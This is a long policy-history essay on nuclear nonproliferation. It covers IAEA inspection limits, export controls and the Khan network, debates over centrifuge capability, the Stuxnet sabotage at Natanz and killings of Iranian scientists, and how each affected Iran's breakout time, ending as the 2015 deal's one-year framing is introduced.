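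Inspectors cannot see everything, even in a state with a protocol. They need a reason to visit a place that the state has not declared, and they depend on satellite pictures, trade records, tips from intelligence agencies and luck to find one. A small centrifuge plant is hard to find because it gives off little heat and fits in an ordinary industrial building. The protocol allows inspectors to sample air, soil and water over wide areas to look for hidden plants, but only once the board has approved the method, which it has not done. The agency largely cannot inspect work on weapon design that uses no nuclear material, so outsiders learn little about weaponization time from the protocol.

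The inspectorate is also small. In the early 2020s, the IAEA counted about 275 inspectors who regularly went into the field to cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Barnard and colleagues had wanted 300 for a single enrichment plant. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because cameras, seals and remote sensors now do much of the work that Barnard's group expected people to do, and most of the locations are simple.

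States can also refuse to sign the protocol, and those most worth inspecting have the most reason to do so. Iran signed in December 2003, after the IAEA had begun to uncover nearly two decades of undeclared work, and applied the terms voluntarily without ratifying them. It stopped applying them in February 2006, when the agency's board voted to report it to the Security Council. Inspectors could still count the uranium at Iran's declared plants but lost access to the workshops that made its centrifuges.

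## Export controls and the time they bought, 1974 to 2004

Export controls are meant to stop a government from buying what it would need to make weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so that it must go without or spend years making its own. They rely on sellers, whereas inspections need the consent of the inspected state, which can withdraw it, as North Korea did in 2002.

### How supply controls work

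A trigger list names equipment and materials made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors, reprocessing plants and centrifuges. Selling a listed item triggers a requirement that the buyer accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material the item produces or processes. A dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as precision machine tools and high-strength aluminum. A company that wants to export an item on either list must apply to its own government for a license, and officials check who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use the item. If goods leave without a license or under a false description, customs officers and navies can try to seize them in transit, which is called interdiction.

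Export controls do not make a bomb impossible. A buyer who has been refused can try another seller, pay a middleman, learn to make the goods at home or accept poorer ones. All of these take time, and the attempts to buy may alert intelligence agencies.

The NPT requires its members to attach safeguards to nuclear exports but doesn't list the equipment this covers. In 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting under Claude Zangger, a Swiss official, to agree on a list, which the Zangger Committee published in 1974. Before the list came out, India exposed a bigger gap in the controls when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India called the device peaceful. It had not joined the NPT, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. France, a major exporter, was also outside the treaty and took no part in Zangger's committee.

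The United States responded by bringing together six other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, included a trigger list and asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to anyone. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each member enforces them through its own export law. The group then held no full meeting until 1991. After inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's secret program had come from Western companies, the members adopted a dual-use list in 1992. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons only if all of the buyer's nuclear material was under safeguards. The controls had therefore been weak while Pakistan was buying its centrifuge plant.

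### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, grew out of a treaty that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in March 1970, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. The next year he took charge of a project to enrich uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

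Pakistan bought much of what it needed from those European suppliers. The trigger lists described enrichment equipment in general terms, and several governments interpreted them as not covering individual components. Britain restricted exports of one type of power supply in 1978, after a question in Parliament, but Pakistan had already received a shipment. Zangger's committee did not list centrifuge components until 1984. By the mid-1980s Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium.

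Better export control lists would have helped, but governments also failed to act on what they knew. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over the enrichment program in April 1979, then restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and Pakistan became an ally. Henry Sokolski writes in his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection he edited, that Washington had intelligence about Khan but did not act on it.

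Around 1987, Khan and his associates began to sell centrifuge drawings and parts. Iran, an early customer, bought drawings and sample parts for Pakistan's first centrifuge model. In the mid-1990s it bought parts for about 500 more machines, many of them used and in poor condition, and drawings for a better model. Libya tried to buy a whole program. Starting in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and the parts for 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of the better model. It also bought uranium hexafluoride and documents on weapon design. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges of both models, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time.

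In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, describes how the Khan network was caught. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they had penetrated the network thoroughly enough to follow a cargo from the factory. In October 2003 they had the German-owned ship BBC China diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and in December it announced it was giving up its program. Iran had meanwhile begun to tell the IAEA about its own purchases. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reported that he had admitted supplying at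 least three nations.

In 2004 the UN Security Council tightened the controls again by passing Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Until then, a company in a country outside the suppliers' groups might have broken no law by making centrifuge parts for export.

### Why weapons projects became slower

If controls failed this badly, one would expect states to have reached the bomb faster as the technology spread. The opposite happened. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counted 17 states that had started a dedicated weapons project. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in 1970 or later, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Six gave up, and Iran's project was unresolved. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist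 at the University of Southern California, gives a length for each project in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book from which he adapted the article:

| Project | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
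| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 (by 2011) | Unresolved |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

Hymans blames poor management for most of the slowdown. Building a bomb requires many skilled people to cooperate for years on work that nobody can do well on command. The early projects mostly left scientists alone, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Later ones mostly belonged to governments with weak institutions, whose leaders bullied their scientists and set impossible deadlines. Iraq's centrifuge team was told to get a machine running in 45 days. The team's leader privately thought it would take two years, and the rotor cracked on its first test. Libya could buy everything in Khan's catalog but couldn't make it work, and IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment in its original crates.

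He gives export controls only part of the credit. He thinks they became a formidable obstacle in the 1990s, when suppliers expanded the lists and began to enforce them, but that projects had started to slow at least 20 years earlier. He does accept that the NPT system closed off the most straightforward routes to a bomb.

The average of 17 years comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. It also depends on what counts as success. Hymans ends North Korea's project at its second test, in 2009, because he considers the 2006 test a failure. He counts from the decision to seek a bomb to a successful test or a weapon in service, so his figures include the years after a state has its fissile material. Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium several years before he counts its project as complete. Because his figures cover whole programs, they are weak evidence about breakout time.

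Given the dates, controls could also explain more of the delay than he allows. Most of the later projects were still running in the 1980s or 1990s, so stricter controls could have slowed their last years even if they cannot explain their slow early years. Poor management can also make controls more effective, since a badly run program is less able to replace a part it cannot buy.

### How hard a simple centrifuge is to build

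R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department on proliferation, attacked export controls more directly. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. If he is right, a state that the control lists keep from buying a good centrifuge can still build one that is good enough for a bomb.

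Kemp's history starts with a failure of secrecy. The basic modern centrifuge came out of a Soviet program that used captured German and Austrian scientists, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe. They went home in 1956, and in 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. Between 1958 and 1960, the US government publicly released his reports explaining how it worked. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has traced how Washington set out in 1960, with its Western European allies, to bring further research under secrecy and export controls. By then the reports were already public. Centrifuge programs followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and Kemp found that almost all of them started from Zippe's work.

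The US government had also paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop the Soviet centrifuge design further, partly to learn how difficult the machine would be for a smaller country to build. According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months. Australia's centrifuge program began in 1965 with a staff of two.

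In his chapter of Sokolski's volume, Kemp counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen started with simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 rather than 14 in his summary of Kemp's article.) Prototypes typically took 10 to 20 engineers one or two years to build.

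On this view, even the Khan network did less harm than its reputation suggests. The design Khan stole was advanced and hard to make, and his drawings lacked important specifications. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine to build this one. Montgomery reports Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while independent programs with simple machines took two on average. Iran and Libya then inherited the same design. Montgomery goes further and calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. The customers lost time, and because they all used the same parts, their orders helped intelligence agencies find them.

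Kemp's cases show that a small group can build a working centrifuge from public information, but they are weaker evidence that any government could build a plant. A plant needs thousands of machines that run for months, a supply of uranium hexafluoride and people who can keep it all working. Many of the countries in his history, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, also had far stronger industries than Libya. Pakistan, too, might have taken longer than two years on a simple machine.

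Montgomery's verdict is harder to accept. It assumes that Khan's customers would have done about as well or better alone, and there is no sign that Libya would have. North Korea chose the better of Pakistan's two models and was probably making the parts for it at home by 2009. Montgomery points out that this did not speed up North Korea's first test, which used plutonium, but he accepts that it has undoubtedly added to the country's stockpile. The network is hard to call a success when it sold poor goods to two customers but useful ones to a third.

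### The case for controls

Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kemp accepts that they force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time finding and fixing faults, and accept less powerful machines. In *3 Questions*, an interview with MIT News, Kemp also said that barriers to technology can make a state's internal weaknesses worse, and named Libya and possibly Iraq as states that such weaknesses had held back.

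Iran is the best example of these delays. It bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not run a cascade of 164 machines until 2006. Its standard model was a version of the design Khan had stolen in the 1970s, which Urenco had already abandoned. According to Montgomery, Iran recognized that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new one until 2009, more than a decade after buying the drawings for Pakistan's better model. The better machines needed special steel or carbon fiber, which Iran had trouble making and kept trying to buy abroad.

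A country with poor centrifuges can compensate by building more of them. By 2014 Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges, most of them an old model. About 380 modern commercial machines could have done the same work. Building so many took Iran more time and money, and it made the plant at Natanz much larger and easier to find. This was probably the most valuable effect of export controls in Iran.

Some of the delay had other causes. Iran suspended enrichment for most of the period from late 2003 to early 2006 under agreements with Britain, France and Germany. Hymans would also blame Iran's habit of choosing loyal managers over competent ones.

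In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions succeed mainly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programs. They look ineffective, he argued, because researchers usually study the cases in which governments imposed them. In his account, new American laws in the late 1970s made the threat of a cutoff credible. States that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection could foresee the harm and did not start programs. The states that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

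His argument also suggests a different reading of Hymans's table. The last four projects, which began after the American laws, were in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria. If the threat of sanctions had already deterred better-connected states, the remaining projects would tend to belong to isolated governments, which Hymans would also expect to manage them badly. The threat of sanctions would then partly explain the decline in performance. It cannot explain why four of the six projects that started between 1970 and 1978 failed.

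Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes a state more capable of building a bomb. But the program also draws attention to any weapons work, and it gives the state more to lose from sanctions because its reactors may depend on foreign fuel and services.

A sanction punishes a government for what it is doing, while a refused export license denies it a particular item. Miller's evidence supports the threat of sanctions, and it is consistent with Kemp's view that export control lists keep few determined states from building centrifuges.

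### What one would have to know

Saying that a control added three years to a program requires knowing when the program would have finished without it, which nobody can observe. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is skeptical of costly American policies against proliferation, concedes that those policies may have prevented a disaster and that this is hard to prove or disprove.

Delaying one part of a nuclear program can delay the whole program by less, or not at all. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a state needs six years to build its centrifuges, five to produce uranium hexafluoride and seven to prepare a weapon, and works on all three at once. If export controls add two years to the centrifuge work, the program takes eight years instead of seven, a delay of one year. If the weapon took nine years to prepare, the same controls would not delay the program.

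Estimating how much time export controls bought therefore requires knowing which task was slowest and what the state would have done with free access to the market. Pakistan had such good access in the 1970s that it gave up a simpler design, and if Kemp is right, stricter controls might have pushed it back to that design, which was faster. The estimate also depends on how soon the state could make the missing item itself and whether its leaders were in a hurry. Program records and interviews with former staff can answer some of this, as they have for Iraq. For Iran and North Korea, most of it remains guesswork.

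Export controls probably delayed Libya and Iran by years, because both depended on imports and struggled to make parts themselves. They delayed Pakistan much less, because it did most of its buying before the control lists were detailed. They would least delay a technically competent state that was content with a simple centrifuge.

### Delay and breakout time

An export control that only slows the construction of an enrichment plant delays the drop in breakout time that comes when the plant starts up, but doesn't reduce it. Before a state has a plant, its breakout time is measured in years, because it would have to build one first. Once the plant is running, breakout time falls to months, whether the plant took ten years to build or fifteen.

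Suppose a state builds a plant with 5,000 centrifuges, each with a capacity of 1 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.4% U-235 in the waste, the plant needs 4,734 SWU for one significant quantity, which takes about 11 months. If export controls delay the plant by five years, its breakout time on the day it opens is still 11 months. Controls that keep the state from building better centrifuges lengthen the breakout time itself. If the state could have bought the materials for 5-SWU machines, the same number of centrifuges would need only ten weeks, so denying it those materials adds about nine months.

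The state can make up much of the lost time without importing anything. In about seven months of legal enrichment, the plant with poor machines could make 761 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, enough feed for one significant quantity. From that stock, it would need only about four months to break out. Export controls do not limit the uranium a state enriches at home, so once the plant opens, keeping breakout time long requires limits on the stock and on the number of machines.

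Controls can also shorten detection time, because a state that must buy parts and materials abroad leaves traces. North Korea ordered aluminum tubes whose dimensions matched those of Pakistan's better centrifuge, and Montgomery thinks governments could have used this clue to constrain the program if they had handled it better. The same method produced a serious false alarm about Iraq, whose order for aluminum tubes became part of the American case for war in 2003 although the tubes were for rockets. A state that follows Kemp's route and makes simple machines from ordinary materials would place few such orders.

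When the Khan network collapsed, Iran had the drawings, a stock of parts and a large plant under construction at Natanz. It had few working centrifuges, so its breakout time was still years long. But it could make many of the parts itself, and export controls could do little to stop it from assembling them into centrifuges.

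## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, 2005 to 2012

Saboteurs could still damage Iran's centrifuges after they had been assembled. An exiled opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz, in central Iran, in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment during its talks with the Europeans, then broke the IAEA's seals in January 2006 and resumed work. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) suggests that the timing had as much to do with engineering as with diplomacy. Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, notes that Iran's negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said Iran had agreed to suspend only the work that was going smoothly. On this reading, Iran resumed enrichment once its engineers had fixed the problems in the rest of the work.

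The earliest reported sabotage at Natanz used faulty equipment. In 2006 a power supply failure destroyed about 50 centrifuges there, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organization later said that someone had tampered with the power supply. David Albright, the founder of the Institute for Science and International Security, and two colleagues mention a similar case in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). According to press reports, a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey, though the damage was limited.

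### A plant built to cope with breakage

Natanz used the IR-1 centrifuge, Iran's version of the old design that Khan had stolen. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright's institute that as many as 10% of these machines could fail in a year. Langner estimates that they performed at best half as well as the design allowed, probably because Iran ran them at reduced gas pressure to protect the rotors. Iran made up for this by using more of them, since it could build IR-1s faster than they broke.

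Natanz had thousands of fragile centrifuges, and a protection system kept the plant running when one failed. The system cut off any centrifuge that vibrated too much, so that staff could replace it while the others went on enriching. It also released surplus gas if the pressure rose. When President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad toured the plant in 2008, official photographs of the control room showed a screen on which two centrifuges were cut off, which apparently nobody thought necessary to hide.

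Frequent breakage made the plant easier to sabotage without anyone noticing, because a few more broken centrifuges looked like ordinary failures. It also limited what sabotage could achieve, because Iran already had spare machines and a routine for replacing broken ones.

### What Stuxnet did to the machines

Security researchers gave the name Stuxnet to malicious software that took over the plant's control equipment and used it to damage the centrifuges. Researchers know of two main versions, which used different physical effects.

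The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, which put more stress on the rotors. Meanwhile, it replayed a short recording of normal readings to the control room, so the operators saw a plant running as usual. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the computer security company Symantec, traced this version's development back to November 2005 and its release to November 2007 at the latest.

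The attackers seem to have deliberately limited the damage this version did. If the pressure had kept rising, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the software monitored the machines and stopped before that point. Langner concludes that it was meant to shorten the lives of the rotors, since Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause of a mass failure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reached a similar conclusion because the software attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, a large block of the plant. An attack on that scale could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

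The later version, whose release World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* dates to June 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It set the centrifuges to spin about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes. About a month later, it set them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again over 50 minutes. Spinning too fast strains a rotor directly. Slowing down and speeding up takes the rotor through certain speeds at which it vibrates, and each pass can break it.

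Albright and colleagues doubt that the centrifuges ever reached the ordered speeds. They calculate that the 15 minutes would have run out just before the rotors reached the top speed, though the rotors might have broken anyway. In the other attack, the rotors might have lost less than a fifth of their speed before the order to accelerate came.

Langner found that only the pressure version of Stuxnet replayed recorded readings, although many accounts say the speed version did too. The speed version stopped the normal control program during the attack, so any display would have kept showing the last speed before the attack. This was enough to make the display look normal, because the speed of a healthy centrifuge hardly changes. But the attack was cruder than the first, as staff in the hall could have heard 164 machines slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

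The later version could also spread by itself between computers, which led to its discovery. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010, after it had reached computers far outside Iran. Two years later, David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together in an operation called Olympic Games. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

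### The thousand centrifuges

Iran played down the damage. Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". A week earlier the head of Iran's atomic energy organization had claimed that his staff caught the virus before it did any harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (2010) also recorded Iranian officials' claims that the damage was minor.

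The best public evidence comes from the IAEA, whose inspectors counted the cascades at every visit and noted which were enriching. Albright and colleagues collected these counts. The table covers the first two of the plant's three modules, since the third was not yet enriching. The last column gives the number of centrifuges, at 164 per cascade.

| Date | First module: cascades enriching | Second module: cascades enriching | Second module: cascades disconnected | Machines enriching |
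|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 4,592 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 3,936 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 3,772 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 3,936 |
| 28 August 2010 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 3,772 |

In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed, the most up to then. By the end of January, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades in the second module, a total of 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges, or 11.5% of those installed in November, had broken and that Iran had replaced them.

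Ordinary wear would not explain so many failures so quickly. About 5,900 machines were spinning in November, including those running without gas. If 10% of them failed in a year, Iran would lose about 150 in three months, less than a sixth of the estimated loss.

It is less certain that Stuxnet was the cause. Albright and colleagues call it a reasonable explanation, and their best evidence comes from the code. After an attack, Stuxnet left the machines running at almost exactly the IR-1's design speed, and the highest speed it ordered was close to the most the rotor can withstand. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet attacked, because the IAEA did not know which kind was installed there. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together, though they found it odd that such a batch would have taken so long to break. Albright's institute estimated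 that about 2,000 IR-1s had broken since the plant started in 2007. USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks* lists poor assembly, a shortage of good parts and the plant's own elaborate control system as other possible causes. Langner also accepts that the troubles of 2009 may have been unrelated to Stuxnet, since nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected.

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose despite the centrifuge failures, whatever caused them. Monthly output, measured as uranium hexafluoride, went from about 80 kg in the autumn of 2009 to about 120 kg over the winter, even though fewer machines were enriching, and stayed there for most of 2010. The Washington Post, as summarized by Daily Alert, described hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones.

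All enrichment stopped briefly in November 2010. Iran gave no reason, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, wondered whether Stuxnet had caused it. Iran might equally have stopped the plant to clear the malware from its computers. By then the plant had about 1,000 more centrifuges enriching than in August.

The plant produced still more in 2011, but less per machine. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, reported about 150 kg a month from 5,860 machines. That is about 26 grams per machine, down from about 31 grams in 2010. Lasting damage from Stuxnet could explain the decline, but so could wear or bad parts.

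### How much time 1,000 centrifuges are worth

Suppose a plant has 9,000 centrifuges of equal capacity and loses 1,000. Its total capacity falls by a ninth, or about 11%. If capacity is all that limits a breakout, the remaining 8,000 machines need 9/8 of the original time, or 12.5% longer.

If each centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year, the loss would lengthen a breakout from natural uranium by 24 days, from 192 to 216. This assumes that the waste is left at 0.4%, which requires 4,734 SWU. Starting with a stock enriched to 3.67% requires only 1,758 SWU, and the same loss would add 9 days, lengthening the breakout from 71 days to 80. Once the operators have replaced the centrifuges, the breakout time returns to what it was before the damage.

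The plant also produces less in the meantime, so its stock grows more slowly. If replacing the 1,000 machines takes half a year, the plant loses 500 SWU of work. The full 9,000 machines can do that much work in 20 days.

The loss mattered even less at Natanz than in this example, because fewer than half of the installed centrifuges were enriching when the 1,000 broke, and most of the broken ones seem to have been among those that were not. Between November and January the number of working cascades fell only from 24 to 23. A breakout using only the working cascades would have taken about 4% longer.

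In February 2010 Iran began to enrich some of its uranium to nearly 20%, which mattered more for its breakout time than the broken centrifuges did. Enriching a bomb's worth of material to that level cut the work remaining to reach weapons grade by more than two-thirds. Iran would need years to build up enough of this material, but no plausible number of broken IR-1s could have offset the change.

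### Two years, or nothing at all

Officials claimed a much longer delay than this arithmetic allows. Sanger reported in 2012 that internal estimates in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said that Iran could not build a bomb before 2015, and Israeli officials credited covert action for part of the delay. The American and Israeli officials did not publish their reasoning, and some had an interest in the operation looking successful.

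The loss of 1,000 centrifuges cannot account for 18 months of lost enrichment. To lose that much output, a plant with 9,000 machines would have to stand idle for the full 18 months or run without 1,000 of them for more than 13 years.

The officials may have meant that the attack delayed the plant's expansion, and the IAEA's counts give this some support. About 4,900 centrifuges were enriching uranium at Natanz in June 2009. The number then fell, and it was still only about 4,800 in November 2010. Albright and colleagues took a similar view in a February 2011 update, which Dawn reported. They called the attack's effect significant because it had delayed the plant's expected growth and used up part of a limited supply of centrifuges, but they added that it had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium.

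This is the strongest argument for the official figure, but it assumes that Iran would otherwise have kept adding machines at its earlier pace. Iran had thousands of installed centrifuges that it was not using, which suggests that something other than the number of machines was holding it back. It may have been short of skilled staff, or it may have been in no hurry.

Langner also gives a figure of two years, though his own evidence makes it hard to accept. He counts about 4,000 centrifuges operating in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in reserve, most of them apparently installed but idle, so he argues that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set Iran back by no more than two years. He points out that an earthquake in 1981 destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan, which got the bomb anyway. But if Iran could have recovered from the loss of all its operating centrifuges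 in two years, losing 1,000 should have delayed it much less. He explains the difference by arguing that Stuxnet also affected the engineers, who could not understand why their centrifuges kept breaking and may have lost confidence in the whole system. This is plausible and fits Hymans's view that such projects depend on how well people work, but nobody has measured the effect.

Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, took nearly the opposite view in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. Like Albright and colleagues, she used the IAEA's data on centrifuges and uranium, but she looked at a longer period, in which the number of operating centrifuges grew. She concluded that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and that in hindsight it may have helped Iran. It could have done so,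 for example, by exposing weaknesses that engineers could then fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reported that she found many claims of success but little that anyone could verify.

The later growth in production does not prove that Stuxnet did no harm, because Stuxnet may have been holding production down before the growth began. In the autumn of 2009 some 4,000 machines produced about 80 kg a month, and a few months later slightly fewer machines produced 120 kg. Something was wrong with the plant in 2009, and if it was Stuxnet, the later rise was partly a recovery. It is also hard to show that the attack helped Iran, because one would have to know how carefully Iran would have run the plant without it.

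The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a more moderate conclusion the same year, drawing on technical studies of the code and on Iran's production record. He wrote that "at best" Stuxnet temporarily slowed enrichment, according to a Cato Institute commentary that quotes him. The commentary adds that Iran's cumulative production of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. If enriched further to weapons grade, the first amount would have yielded slightly less than one significant quantity and the second about seven.

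Lindsay's reading fits the record best. Sabotage probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges and slowed the plant's growth for perhaps a year. This lengthened breakout time by days or weeks, but the effect did not last and was small compared with what Iran gained from its growing stock of uranium.

Even this conclusion rests on incomplete records. In *Stuxnet revisited*, a Hertie School talk, Lindsay pointed out that secret operations, and Stuxnet especially, are hard to study because they are designed to stay hidden. More recent work has moved away from counting centrifuges. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* (Aanonsen, 2025) examines how the attack came to be seen as strategically important.

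Sanger also reported that the United States wanted to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz. If Stuxnet helped prevent or delay an air strike, it was useful to the United States even if it hardly slowed enrichment. This cannot be tested with the IAEA's data either.

### Saving sabotage for a breakout

Barzashka's criticism of Stuxnet's timing matters more for breakout time than the number of centrifuges it broke. In 2009 Iran was making reactor-grade uranium under inspection and was not racing for a bomb, so it had time to replace the centrifuges it lost. In a passage that Firstpost quotes, she argued that a cyberattack on a plant already producing weapons-grade material could have given other governments valuable time.

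Suppose the plant with 9,000 centrifuges begins a breakout from its stock of 3.67% uranium, which would take 71 days, and an attack then stops the whole plant for 30 days. The breakout now takes 101 days, and other governments have 30 more days to respond. If the same attack had happened two years earlier, the plant would have recovered long before the breakout began, and the breakout would still take 71 days.

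An attack kept in reserve can delay a breakout only after the attackers detect it, so it adds no time if the breakout happens at a plant they haven't found. The software also has to keep working as the plant changes. Langner notes that Iran changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades over time, which would have made the pressure attack useless. If the plant's engineers find the software before the attackers use it, the attackers lose the option.

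The attackers would also have had little control over Stuxnet once it was inside. It had no way to switch itself off on an infected controller, and Langner writes that in August 2010 Iran cut the connection the attackers had used to monitor and update it, after which it ran without them.

*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton 2017) used Stuxnet as its test case and found that cyberattackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure rather than information networks. Langner thinks that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working cascade of IR-1s with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have behaved differently. Such a test would have been a large investment for damage that Iran could repair from its stores. An attack on the supply of replacements would probably have delayed Iran longer. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was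 Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (Zetter) describes one such attack, an explosion in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant.

### The killings of 2010 to 2012

While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges, assassins were killing Iranian scientists and engineers. On 12 January 2010 a bomb killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, a particle physicist at the University of Tehran whose connection to the nuclear program remains disputed. On 29 November that year, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to two cars in Tehran. One bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and the other wounded Fereydoun Abbasi, a physicist under UN Security Council sanctions. Gunmen shot and killed Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in July 2011. In January 2012 another car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who handled purchasing for Natanz.

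Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. The United States denied any part in them, and Israel did not comment. In February 2012 NBC News reported that American officials believed an Iranian opposition group had carried out the killings with Israeli training. The group denied this.

The killings did not visibly slow enrichment. The number of operating centrifuges rose by more than half, from 3,772 in August 2010 to 5,860 in the autumn of 2011. This was to be expected, because by then Iran had been running IR-1s for years and hundreds of people knew how to operate them. Abbasi recovered and became head of the atomic energy organization within three months of the attack on him.

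The killings could have mattered more for weaponization time, which depends on fewer specialists. But in 2007 US intelligence concluded that Iran had stopped its organized work on weapon design in 2003. If nobody was building a weapon, the loss of a specialist delayed nothing at the time, and it would slow a later attempt only if Iran had failed to train a successor, which outsiders cannot observe. Fear caused by the killings might also have slowed the program by driving some scientists away and tying up others in security checks, or sped it up by making the rest more determined. The public evidence does not show which effect was larger.

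Iranian officials complained that international bodies had published the names of their scientists and so helped the killers find them. In September 2012 Abbasi told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said an explosion had cut the power lines to Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, the month before, and he found it suspicious that inspectors had asked to visit the site the next morning. Iran kept admitting inspectors to its declared plants, so detection time there did not change. But inspectors had also been asking to interview scientists about past weapons work, and Iran now had a reason to refuse that was hard to dismiss.

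## How the 2015 deal was built around a one-year breakout time

### From a red line to a number of months

In September 2012, Israel's prime minister held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, argued that neither diplomacy nor sanctions had stopped Iran's program. He divided enrichment for a bomb into low, medium and high stages and put his line before the end of the medium stage. Iran was then partway through that stage, enriching to nearly 20%. He expected Iran to finish it by the following summer at the latest, and then to need only months or weeks to produce enough material for a first bomb.

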